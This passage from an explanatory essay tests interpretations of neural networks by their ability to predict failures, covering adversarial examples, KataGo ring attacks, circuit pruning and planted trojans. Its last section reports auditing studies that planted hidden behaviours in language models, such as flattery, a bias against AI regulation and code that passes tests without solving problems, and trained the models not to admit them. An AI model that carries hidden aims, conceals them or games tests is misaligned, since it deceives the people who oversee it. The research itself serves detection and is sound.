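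The chance of a lucky success is harder to handle, because nobody knows it beforehand. The illustration used 10%, but the actual figure depends on the network, the size of the change and the similarity of the two classes. Researchers have to measure it with matched random controls, which are changes that share everything with the attack except the property named in the interpretation. A poorly matched control, such as the shuffled masks that Pearce and colleagues used on a network trained to withstand noise, can make lucky successes look rarer than they are.

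### The fast gradient attack

Matched controls can show that an attack works better than chance, but the attack may still work for a different reason than its inventors gave. One of the best-known attacks on neural networks may be an example.

Early speculation blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite, that networks are too linear. If a network's error rises in a nearly straight line as the image changes, the gradient at the original image already reveals the most damaging small change, and there is no need for a long search. Their fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel value up or down by ε, calculates the gradient once and adds

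η = ε sign(∇ₓ*J*)

to the image *x*, where *J* is the network's error.

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε set to 0.25, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε at 0.1, another network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues counted the success of a method so simple and quick to compute as evidence for their explanation.

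A successful gradient attack is a weak test of the linear explanation, because a step along the gradient often raises a strongly curved function too. Suppose the error is *x*³ and the attacker starts at *x* = 1, where the gradient is 3. A linear approximation predicts that a step of 0.5 will raise the error by 1.5, but the error actually rises by 2.375, from 1 to 3.375. The attack succeeds even though the linear prediction is badly wrong. Counting successful attacks would miss this discrepancy, which shows up only when the size of the increase is measured.

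Goodfellow and colleagues also made predictions that could more easily have been wrong. They expected radial basis function networks, which are confident only near particular points, to resist the attack because they are much less linear. Such a network still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They also proposed that deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, which would explain why different networks make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a linear classifier both got an attacked digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis function network. These results support the linear explanation better than the attack's high success rate does, because there would be no reason to expect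 them if extreme nonlinearity were the cause.

### The dispute over linearity

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) accepts that the method works but disputes the explanation. The linear argument relies on images having many pixels, so that tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the classifier's score. But the score for the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the change remains the same fraction of it. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels square, giving them about 50 times as many pixels, a linear classifier was no easier to fool with changes that looked equally large to people.

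Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. In their toy task, the left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. An attacker who follows its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, and a person would change their answer by the time the classifier does. So linear behaviour isn't enough to cause adversarial examples, and the linear explanation doesn't predict which tasks will have them or how large the changes must be. Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that adversarial examples occur when the boundary between two classes tilts in directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data.

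Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linearity directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and its slope changes wherever an input crosses from one piece into another. They developed a way to find every crossing on a straight line between two images. The lines between images and their attacked versions crossed many pieces, although on the strictest reading of the linear explanation, both images should lie on the same piece. These lines usually crossed more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of normally trained networks.

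Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that this reading is stricter than the explanation requires, because crossing many pieces would not matter if they all had nearly the same slope. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that the path crossed up to five times fewer pieces in networks trained to resist attacks, so the more robust networks were more linear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers are not more robust.

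The linear explanation could still be right, because the attack needs only the combined effect of the gradient's entries along the attack's direction. There is one entry for every pixel value, and the entries can change a great deal while their combined effect stays fairly steady. Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted the class scores of one attacked digit against ε, and the lines looked conspicuously straight over long stretches. Settling the question would require comparing the actual rise in each image's error with the rise predicted from the first gradient, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

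Sotoudeh and Thakur think the linear explanation stayed popular because the attack was effective. That was a poor reason to accept the explanation, because the attack would have worked about as well if Tanay and Griffin were right. In their account, the decision boundary also lies close to the data, and a single step along the gradient will often cross it.

### A weakness that people learned to repeat

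Filan's example of the Go-playing attacker came from work on the program KataGo, in which search found the weakness before people described it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent through repeated play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights or gradients. After training with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

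A Go expert on the team studied the game records and learned to do the same without a computer's help. Playing on a public server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the team. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which normally makes a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people then used ring attacks to beat several other Go programs.

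These wins were a severe test of the claim that KataGo misjudges large rings, because the expert built the attacks by hand and people do not beat programs of this strength by luck. The description also transferred to other programs better than the trained opponent did. That opponent won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, while people who understood the idea could beat both.

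The wins do not show why KataGo misjudges rings. Its developer, David Wu, suggested that the cause may be how the network counts liberties, the empty points next to a connected group of stones. A group survives as long as it has liberties. Each layer of a convolutional network like KataGo's passes information only between neighbouring points on the board, so the network could count liberties by having each point add its own to its neighbour's total and pass on the sum. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. A surrounded ring would then seem to have plenty of liberties.

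Wu supported the idea with a well-matched control, in which he edited positions to break the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded. KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, and found that the network's activity differed sharply in a few channels of its 26th layer. They described this as a starting point for explaining the mechanism in more detail.

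Wu's explanation suggests that convolution may cause the weakness, though he said he did not know whether other designs would do better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a strong Go program on a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games, again by capturing rings. They concluded that convolution is not the cause and now suspect self-play, which means training a program only against itself. KataGo may still count liberties in the way Wu described, since two kinds of network can share a weakness for different reasons. But the ring attack works whether the cause is convolution or self-play, so researchers could not tell which it was by beating KataGo more often, but they could by attacking a program without convolution.

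Even the word "ring" doesn't fit the network exactly, because KataGo evidently learned about some rings without learning what people mean by a ring. After its developers added ring positions to its training, KataGo defended well against the original attacker. A retrained attacker then won 56% of games against a 2024 version, using a larger and more elongated ring. Tseng and colleagues note that people find such variations subtle and no harder to defend against.

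### When a search produces the interpretation

A search can also mislead at an earlier stage, when researchers use it to find the interpretation. Gao and colleagues found the circuits in their sparse language models by pruning. They gave every node an on/off switch and adjusted the switches by gradient descent to keep both the error on one task and the number of remaining nodes low. This method searches for any small set of nodes that can do the task, so it might find one even if the full model does the task in another way.

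A replication from February 2026 gives reason to doubt circuits found by pruning. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones and that the circuits look readable. The researcher then made a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary version, the model had to continue a phrase such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she" to match the name. In the nonsense version, the correct word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time.

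The circuit for the ordinary task needed about ten nodes, so a circuit's size is somewhat informative. But if pruning can produce a working circuit for a rule the model never learned, finding one is weak evidence that the model follows the rule. In Mayo's terms, the interpretation could easily have passed that test even if it were false.

In another experiment, the model had to complete prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The pruning used only prompts with one man and one woman. On these, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. With two men or two women, the second rule always gives the wrong answer. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it must have been matching the first name. The researcher repeated the pruning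 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of the resulting circuits scored close to zero on the same-gender prompts.

Some nodes also changed roles once pruning had removed the rest of the model. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. An attention head that had focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly after pruning. The circuit still worked because the head passed on almost nothing from the other words.

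These results cast doubt on the inference that if a small circuit can do a task by itself, the full model does the task the same way. They do not show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. The replication used models trained on simple stories instead of Python code. It also usually set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average activation, and the researcher thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits.

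The replication did not test the bracket attack. The failure on long nested lists occurred in the full model, so it remains evidence about that model even if pruning is unreliable. It supports the claim that the model averages a signal over the text, but gives much less support to the claim that the circuit is complete, or that each of its seven nodes has the same role in the full model as in the pruned one.

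The results also do not count against sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models.

The same-gender prompts show how a failing input could have exposed a bad circuit. Someone who believed in the opposite-gender rule would predict that the model completes "when Leo was at the store, Samuel urged" with "her". The full model would usually answer "him", so a single prompt would usually be enough to cast doubt on the interpretation. The circuit's high score on the prompts used for pruning could not have revealed this problem. Another suggested remedy is to switch off many different random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, which would expose a circuit that works only when one particular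 combination of nodes is missing.

### Predicting where the network will not fail

An attack based on a false interpretation can succeed by luck, or because a rival interpretation predicts the same failure. Random controls and a fixed number of attempts can't rule out the second possibility. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, discuss a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. The model may associate doctors with men, or it may use the masculine by default, as Spanish often does.

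Suppose an investigator favours the first account and predicts that the model will use the masculine even for a doctor whom the text identifies as a woman. If the model does so, the mistake could come from the bias or from a habit of using the masculine for everyone. The investigator also needs to predict that the model will correctly use the feminine for a nurse whom the text identifies as a woman, because the default account predicts an error there.

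To extend the earlier illustration, suppose the interpretation and its rival each have a 30% chance of being true, with a 40% chance that neither is. The predicted failure has a 90% chance of happening if either is true, and a 10% chance of happening by luck if neither is. After one success, the probability that the interpretation is true rises to 270/580, or about 47%. Further successes of the same kind can bring it close to 50% but never above, because each one supports the rival equally.

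The next test uses an input on which the rival predicts a failure and the interpretation does not. Suppose the network has a 90% chance of answering correctly if the interpretation is true, 10% if the rival is true, and 90% if neither is. A correct answer then raises belief in the interpretation to 243/306, or about 79%, which no number of further failures could have done.

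## Does the lack of an attack show that the interpretation is wrong?

If a network always gets its answers right in the way an interpretation describes, the interpretation can't lead anyone to a failing input, because there isn't one. People who think the adversarial criterion is too strict can point to networks like this, and also to networks that do fail, but for reasons unrelated to what a true interpretation describes.

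### A network with no failing inputs

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Both numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The team trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

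The paper gives the final test accuracy as "near 100%" in one place and as perfect in another, but the test loss shows that it is perfect. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If the network answers wrongly, some other answer is at least as probable as the right one, so *p* is at most ½ and −log *p* is at least 0.69. One mistake among the roughly 8,900 test inputs would therefore make the loss at least 0.00008. The reported loss is 0.00000024, more than 300 times smaller. The network had also learned all the training inputs, so there is no input it gets wrong.

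Researchers understand few networks as well as this one, which adds by rotation in three steps. It has no failing inputs, so no interpretation of it could pass a test that required finding one.

1. The embedding represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for several frequencies *w* = 2π*k*/113. At each frequency, this places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two rotations with the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine.
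3. The score for each possible answer *c* is a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. For any other answer, at least some of them are well below 1.

The main network uses five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas in these sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3%, and accuracy did not change. When they instead kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70%. Four networks trained from other random starts used different frequencies, and each did worse than chance when its frequencies were removed.

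### Recovering a secret rule

A network may also make mistakes that a good interpretation does not predict. In 2023, Casper labelled MNIST digits 0 or 1 according to a secret rule, trained a small network on the labels, and challenged people to recover the rule from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn describe how they recovered it in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

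Casper later explained in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the rule depends on an image's distance from one particular picture of a 1, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. Images at a small distance, which resemble the picture, and images at a large distance, which resemble its negative, get the label 1. Those in between get 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn stated the rule differently. They multiplied each pixel value *x* by *t* − ½, where *t* is the value of the same pixel in the special picture, and added up the products. Images with a total in a middle range get the label 0. If the special picture is purely black and white, the two rules are the same, because then

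|*x* − *t*| = *t* − 2*x*(*t* − ½)

for every *x* between 0 and 1. The distance falls in exact proportion as the total rises.

Their rule matched the network's answers on 96.2% of images. They also explained how the network applies the rule. Of the 200 neurons in the second-to-last layer, 48 detect the picture, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. To test this explanation, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from other images that should have had the same effect if the explanation was right. Between 93% and 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

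The solution did not involve making the network fail, and it would not have helped much with that. The claim that the network computes the secret rule implies that its answers are right, but the network got about 4% of test images wrong, and the interpretation does not explain which ones.

Pearce and colleagues later read the same rule from the weights of a bilinear network they had trained on the task. They needed neither the images nor a hint, although their method does not work on Casper's original network. The bilinear network had one large positive eigenvalue. The positive regions of its eigenvector match the special picture and the negative regions match the picture's negative. Because the network squares the result, either match counts. Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to come from overfitting, and one of them lowers the score for diagonal shapes. The main eigenvector describes what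 the network does correctly, so someone looking for a failing input would do better to start with the flaw involving diagonals, perhaps by adding a faint diagonal stroke to an image that the network only just labels 1.

Naming the rule can also be too easy a test of understanding. Casper published the special picture as a hint and reports that one person then found the rule by playing with the network, without analysing its internals. The tests on individual neurons are therefore better evidence about the mechanism than naming the rule is.

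### When other parts compensate

Most interpretations describe only part of a network, so a correct one can suggest an error that another part of the network prevents.

Suppose, for example, that someone has discovered only the part of the addition network that uses *k* = 14. At this frequency, the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for an answer that is too high by 8. This person might reasonably expect the network to confuse 37 with 45 when it adds 100 and 50. The attack fails, even though the account of this part is correct, because the network also uses *k* = 35, where the cosine for the same wrong answer is −0.990.

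Other true claims have no consequences for the network's answers. For example, the embedding also represents numbers at a sixth frequency, but the later parts of the network hardly use it, so someone could describe that frequency perfectly without being able to predict any of the network's errors.

Researchers can still test a partial account if they first remove the parts that compensate. If they delete the other four frequencies from the scores, the right answer and the answers 8 above and below it should be almost tied. This prediction is specific and could be wrong, but it concerns an edited network, and the original would still answer every input correctly.

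### Patterns that people cannot describe

Image classifiers raise a different problem, because some of what they learn may be impossible to put into words. Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where they treat a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number *f*(*x*) to each image *x*. For two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst small change to every image. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robust.

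To find out whether classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each image in a training set. They used gradient search to change each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and then relabelled the image to match. An image that people would still recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

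| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, with a random new class for each | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, with the same new class for every image of a given class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a classifier that learns from visible shapes will call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than chance. The classifier in that row was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the small changes, and the patterns in those changes must also help classify ordinary photographs.

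When the new classes were random, the attacks could have added faint traces of visible features that happened to suit the new labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this objection in *Discussion and Author Responses* but note that it does not apply to the last row, where the visible features indicate the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as classifiers rely on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This matters for the adversarial criterion because an interpretation may correctly identify the describable features a classifier uses while most of the classifier's errors come from features that nobody can describe. An interpretation may also correctly identify a direction in pixel space as a non-robust feature for "cat", but a person would need a computer to turn that claim into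 an image.

### Features or bugs

Not every adversarial example uses a feature of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks that exploit the quirks of a single network. The search minimised

*L*(*f*, *x*, target) + average of *L*(*fᵢ*, *x*, *y*),

where *L* is the loss, *f* the network under attack, *y* the correct class and *fᵢ* one of ten other networks trained for the same task. The first term rewards changes that make *f* give the target answer. The second rewards changes that leave the other networks' answers correct.

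These attacks worked 98.6% of the time on the original network but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one. Ordinary attacks of the same size transferred 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A new classifier trained on ordinary attacks got 23.7% of normal test images right. One trained on the special attacks got only 2.5% right and gave 75.9% of the images the shifted label, as expected if it had learned from visible shapes.

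Nakkiran also created a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense: telling nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A network trained on this task was robust after a single pass through the training data. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and once the network had fitted almost all of them, a change of 0.01 could fool it on nearly every test image.

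Engstrom and colleagues replied that their original claim allowed for some adversarial examples being bugs. They had argued that fixing bugs would not remove all adversarial examples, because some come from features that help the classifier. The two sides therefore agree that both kinds exist.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both results and examined how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and compared the copies' answers before and after an attack. If the copies' answers hardly changed, they counted the attack as a bug in the original network. By this measure, a sizeable share of the weakest attacks were bugs, while most stronger attacks used non-robust features. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes also affected the two kinds differently. About 95%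 of ordinary attacks still produced the target answer, but about 86% of attacks designed not to transfer stopped working, and the network gave the right answer again.

Neither kind of adversarial example suits the adversarial criterion well. People may be unable to describe a non-robust feature. A bug is specific to one set of weights, so even a good account of what the network has learned from its data may not predict the bug.

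Casper reviewed the earlier evidence in 2023 and concluded that adversarial examples are mostly features, partly because bugs seemed to appear only when someone added a special term to the search. Crawford and colleagues weakened that reason by finding bugs with ordinary gradient search when the changes had to be very small. Casper also concluded that people may never fully explain an ordinary image classifier through features they understand intuitively, though he did not rule out other kinds of full explanation. He took this as a reason to build networks that are more robust and interpretable from the start. This possible limit also counts against a strict reading of the criterion, because people may fail to find an attack they can describe even when their description of the network is true.

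Some researchers doubt that non-robust features are very mysterious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of describable features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine useful features that interfere because of superposition, which would explain why a classifier can learn from attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

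A pattern may also seem impossible to describe only because people are using the wrong terms. Earlier work on networks that multiply modulo a prime found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture appeared because the earlier work used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so multiplication can be rewritten as addition. The network then turns out to use only a few frequencies, and its method is easy to describe. Nobody has found a similar change of terms for photographs.

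### Predictions that are not about failures

Defenders of the criterion can ask for predictions about carefully designed inputs instead of failures. In the MNIST challenge, for example, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked at generated pictures of what excites each neuron and found that some looked like the negative of a 1. They then gave the network the negative of the special picture, which was far from anything in the MNIST training data. The second group of neurons responded as this interpretation predicted, and the network did not make a mistake.

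Correctly predicting every answer the addition network gives would not be enough, because a network that had memorised all 12,769 sums would give the same answers as one that adds by rotation. The predictions have to concern something else, such as the scores of the wrong answers. Based on the sum of the five cosines, with the strengths that Nanda and colleagues measured, the highest-scoring wrong answers should be the two that are 22 away from the right one, such as 15 and 59 for 100 + 50. A random guess among the 112 wrong answers would name one of these two less than 2% of the time, and memorisation gives no reason to expect them. The cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, so there may be exceptions, but the prediction should hold for most sums.

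Defenders can also accept edits and replacements as evidence, both of which are already on Casper's list. But good performance after a replacement is, by itself, weak evidence about mechanism, because someone could replace the whole addition network with a pocket calculator and get perfect answers without learning anything about rotations. Nanda and colleagues' test, which replaced 433 neurons, is better evidence because the rest of the network still had to work with the replacements.

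Edits can also make a correct interpretation look wrong. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tried to switch off their detectors by setting the activations to zero, and the network labeled almost every image 1. The neurons that detect the negative normally have activations below zero, so setting them to zero had partly switched them on. When they instead set each neuron to its lowest activation, the results matched their interpretation. Switching off either group reduced performance to chance on the images that group detects and barely affected performance on the other group's images.

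### When a missing attack counts

When an interpretation predicts a particular failure and the failure does not occur, that is still evidence against the interpretation. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, an attack fails for 30 of the 300 true interpretations and 630 of the 700 false ones, so one failed attack lowers the probability that the interpretation is true from 30% to about 5%. If the interpretation does not imply that the network will fail on some input, the lack of an attack is equally likely whether the interpretation is true or false, and the probability stays at 30%.

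In an intermediate case, the network makes mistakes that the interpretation doesn't explain, as in Casper's second challenge. He trained a transformer to sort pairs of numbers into two groups according to a complicated secret rule. Casper reports that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover the rule, but made a strong case that recovering it was impractical and that the network does almost all its computation in the embeddings. The network seemed to label pairs by comparing them with nearby ones, not by following a neat procedure. Casper accepted this as a solution, with reservations.

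One of those reservations was that nobody had explained the network's errors. On a map of all the pairs, the errors appear only near the curved boundaries between the two groups. The network handles a pattern of irregular bars well, even though the bars also have many boundaries. If it simply compared nearby pairs, it should make mistakes at those boundaries too.

A possible reason is that, under the secret rule, the bars depend on only one of the two numbers, so the network could store that part of the answer in that number's embedding. The curves depend on both numbers. If this is right, a transformer trained on a new rule of the same type should also make its mistakes beside the curves, not the bars, and people could choose pairs it would fail on before running it.

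## How do interpretability tools score when the task is to find planted failures?

When people search a network for failures and find none, their tool may be poor, or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by planting a failure. They then know the right answer, so they can give several tools the same task, count both misses and successes, and calculate how often guessing would succeed.

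### Twelve trojans in one classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They altered or relabelled a small share of the training images, then trained the network for two more passes through the modified data. This lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

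| Type of trojan | Example | Images changed for each trojan | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into any picture gives "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans gives "ruler" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A photograph that happens to contain a fork gives "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

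The team picked the wrong answers at random from the 1,000 classes, which makes lucky guesses rare. Someone might guess that a classifier confuses bees with flies, but not that a fork makes it answer "cicada". Half of the patch and style trojans work on any picture, and each of the others works on only one class. For example, a green star makes the classifier label a wallet "orangutan". To keep the star from affecting other classes, the team also added it to pictures of other things without changing their labels.

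The first test covered 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. Each tool received images that already contained a patch that triggers a trojan, and was scored on how closely the highlighted area matched the patch. Most of the tools did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks outlines and ignores the network. The test was also easier than a real search, because someone looking for an unknown trojan would not have images containing its trigger.

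The other nine tools don't need such pictures. Eight generate images to make the network output the target class, and the ninth, SNAFUE, searches a collection of natural images for suitable patches. Seven of the nine were existing methods: four versions of feature visualisation, ordinary adversarial patches, a trojan-reconstruction method called TABOR, and feature-level adversaries. The team added SNAFUE and a variant of feature-level adversaries that retrains the image generator to produce many different patches. They got 100 pictures from each tool for each trojan and kept the ten that best met the tool's objective.

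Then they asked 1,000 people to identify each trojan's trigger from eight options. Nine groups of 100 each saw the pictures from a different tool, and a tenth group of 100 saw the pictures from all nine. Guessing would give 12.5%, and with 100 people answering a question, a useless tool would usually score within about seven points of that.

SNAFUE, one version of feature visualisation and both kinds of feature-level adversaries did best. TABOR and the two versions of feature visualisation that build pictures from wave patterns did worst, with no convincing sign of success. Even with the best tool, people chose the right trigger only 49% of the time on average, according to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). If everyone who did not recognise a trigger guessed at random among the eight options, that score would mean people recognised it about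 42% of the time.

The group that saw pictures from all nine tools did best overall, but the advantage was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports the team's advice to build a varied toolbox instead of looking for one best method. None of the tools helped people find the style triggers. Three of the four best tools make small patches, which may be a poor way to show a change in the texture of a whole picture.

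Casper and colleagues used two versions of feature visualisation to make pictures of individual neurons inside the network. They chose the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that raised the target class's score most when their activations were doubled. Pictures of these neurons helped people less than pictures of the target class's output neuron did. The researchers suspect that a pattern across many neurons usually carries the trigger, and that many of the pictures showed distracting features with little connection to the trigger.

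### Four secret trojans

The same network contained four more trojans whose triggers the team had kept secret. In 2024 they ran a competition with one challenge to beat the 49% record on the original 12 trojans and another to identify the secret triggers by any means. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with a refined version of the feature-level method.

The second challenge was harder because it offered no list of options. Contestants knew the wrong answer each trigger produced, such as "lawn mower", and had to name the object that caused it. The five entries made 20 guesses, and 15 were right. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson each found all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The chair changed the network's answer only 17.6% of the time, so even a fairly unreliable trojan can be found.

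Both of these entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's method converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction *c* in the network's activation space. It then computes *c* · ∇*ₕs*, where *h* is the list of activations and *s* is the score for a class, to estimate how fast the score rises along that direction. Words that affect the trojaned network much more than the clean one are good candidates for the trigger. People looking for a natural flaw have no clean copy to compare against.

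The scoring gives no credit for discovering anything true about the network other than the planted trigger. The trigger for the "punching bag" trojan was a potted plant, but the entry that used SNAFUE guessed boxing gloves. Boxing gloves and punching bags often appear together in photographs, so boxing gloves may well push this network towards "punching bag" too. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, whose entry found three of the four triggers, noticed a related difficulty. When they generated pictures that maximised a class's score, naturally learned features tended to crowd out the planted one.

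### Timing people who write adversarial texts

Researchers have no list of a network's natural failures to score a tool against, but they can time how long people take to find one. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They had trained a language model as a classifier to screen sentences that continue a story and reject any in which a character gets hurt. They paid people to write a sentence that describes an injury but that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless.

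Some of the writers had two tools. One used the gradient to highlight the words to which the classifier's score was most sensitive. The other listed replacements for any word they clicked, sorted by how much each would lower the score. With these tools, the average time to find a failing text fell from 20 minutes to 13. For a version of the classifier that the team had trained on earlier attacks, it fell from 44 minutes to 26.

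The highlighting is a simple kind of interpretation, but the list of replacements comes from a search on the classifier and requires no interpretation. Ziegler and colleagues did not time people who had only the highlighting, so the result can't show how much the highlighting helped. The experiment is now mainly useful as an early example of measuring a tool by the effort it saves in finding failures that nobody planted.

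### What access to a language model's internals adds

In most of the newer experiments, the investigator is a language model. It can question the target model, use tools and report suspected faults, and researchers can repeat the investigation as often as they like. Researchers usually plant a habit, a false belief or a hidden aim instead of a visual trigger.

Internal access made the largest difference in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model before and after this training on the same unrelated web text, subtracted the activations before training from those after it, and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. When they converted these averages into words,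 many of the words concerned the subject of the training. When they added the averages to the model's activations as it generated text, the text resembled the training data.

An investigator with these results and five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. One that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. However, Minder and colleagues caution that the narrow training itself seems to leave the traces. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, no investigator averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means naming the general topic.

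Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a smaller and less consistent advantage in *AuditBench*, a larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a bias against AI regulation, using two kinds of training data. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviours, which gave 56 models. An investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if one of them was right.

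With chat alone, investigators succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without any access to internals, by having another language model write many varied prompts. The results for the five tools that read or change activations depended on how the models had been trained:

- On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had the simpler training against admitting it, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%.
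- On models that had learned from example conversations and had the same simpler training, it stayed at about 34%.
- On models with the more effective training against admitting the behaviour, it fell by between three and four points.

An investigator with ten guesses could name the planted habit by luck, especially if it is a common one such as flattery. A useful control would be an investigator that lists ten likely habits without questioning the model.

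Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators could fail to use the right evidence when a tool produced it. One of the planted behaviours was to write code that passes a specific set of tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competition problems, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. For the planted bias against AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8, while two tools that used only the model's text reached 15. These scores therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tool, and a better investigator might get more from the same output.

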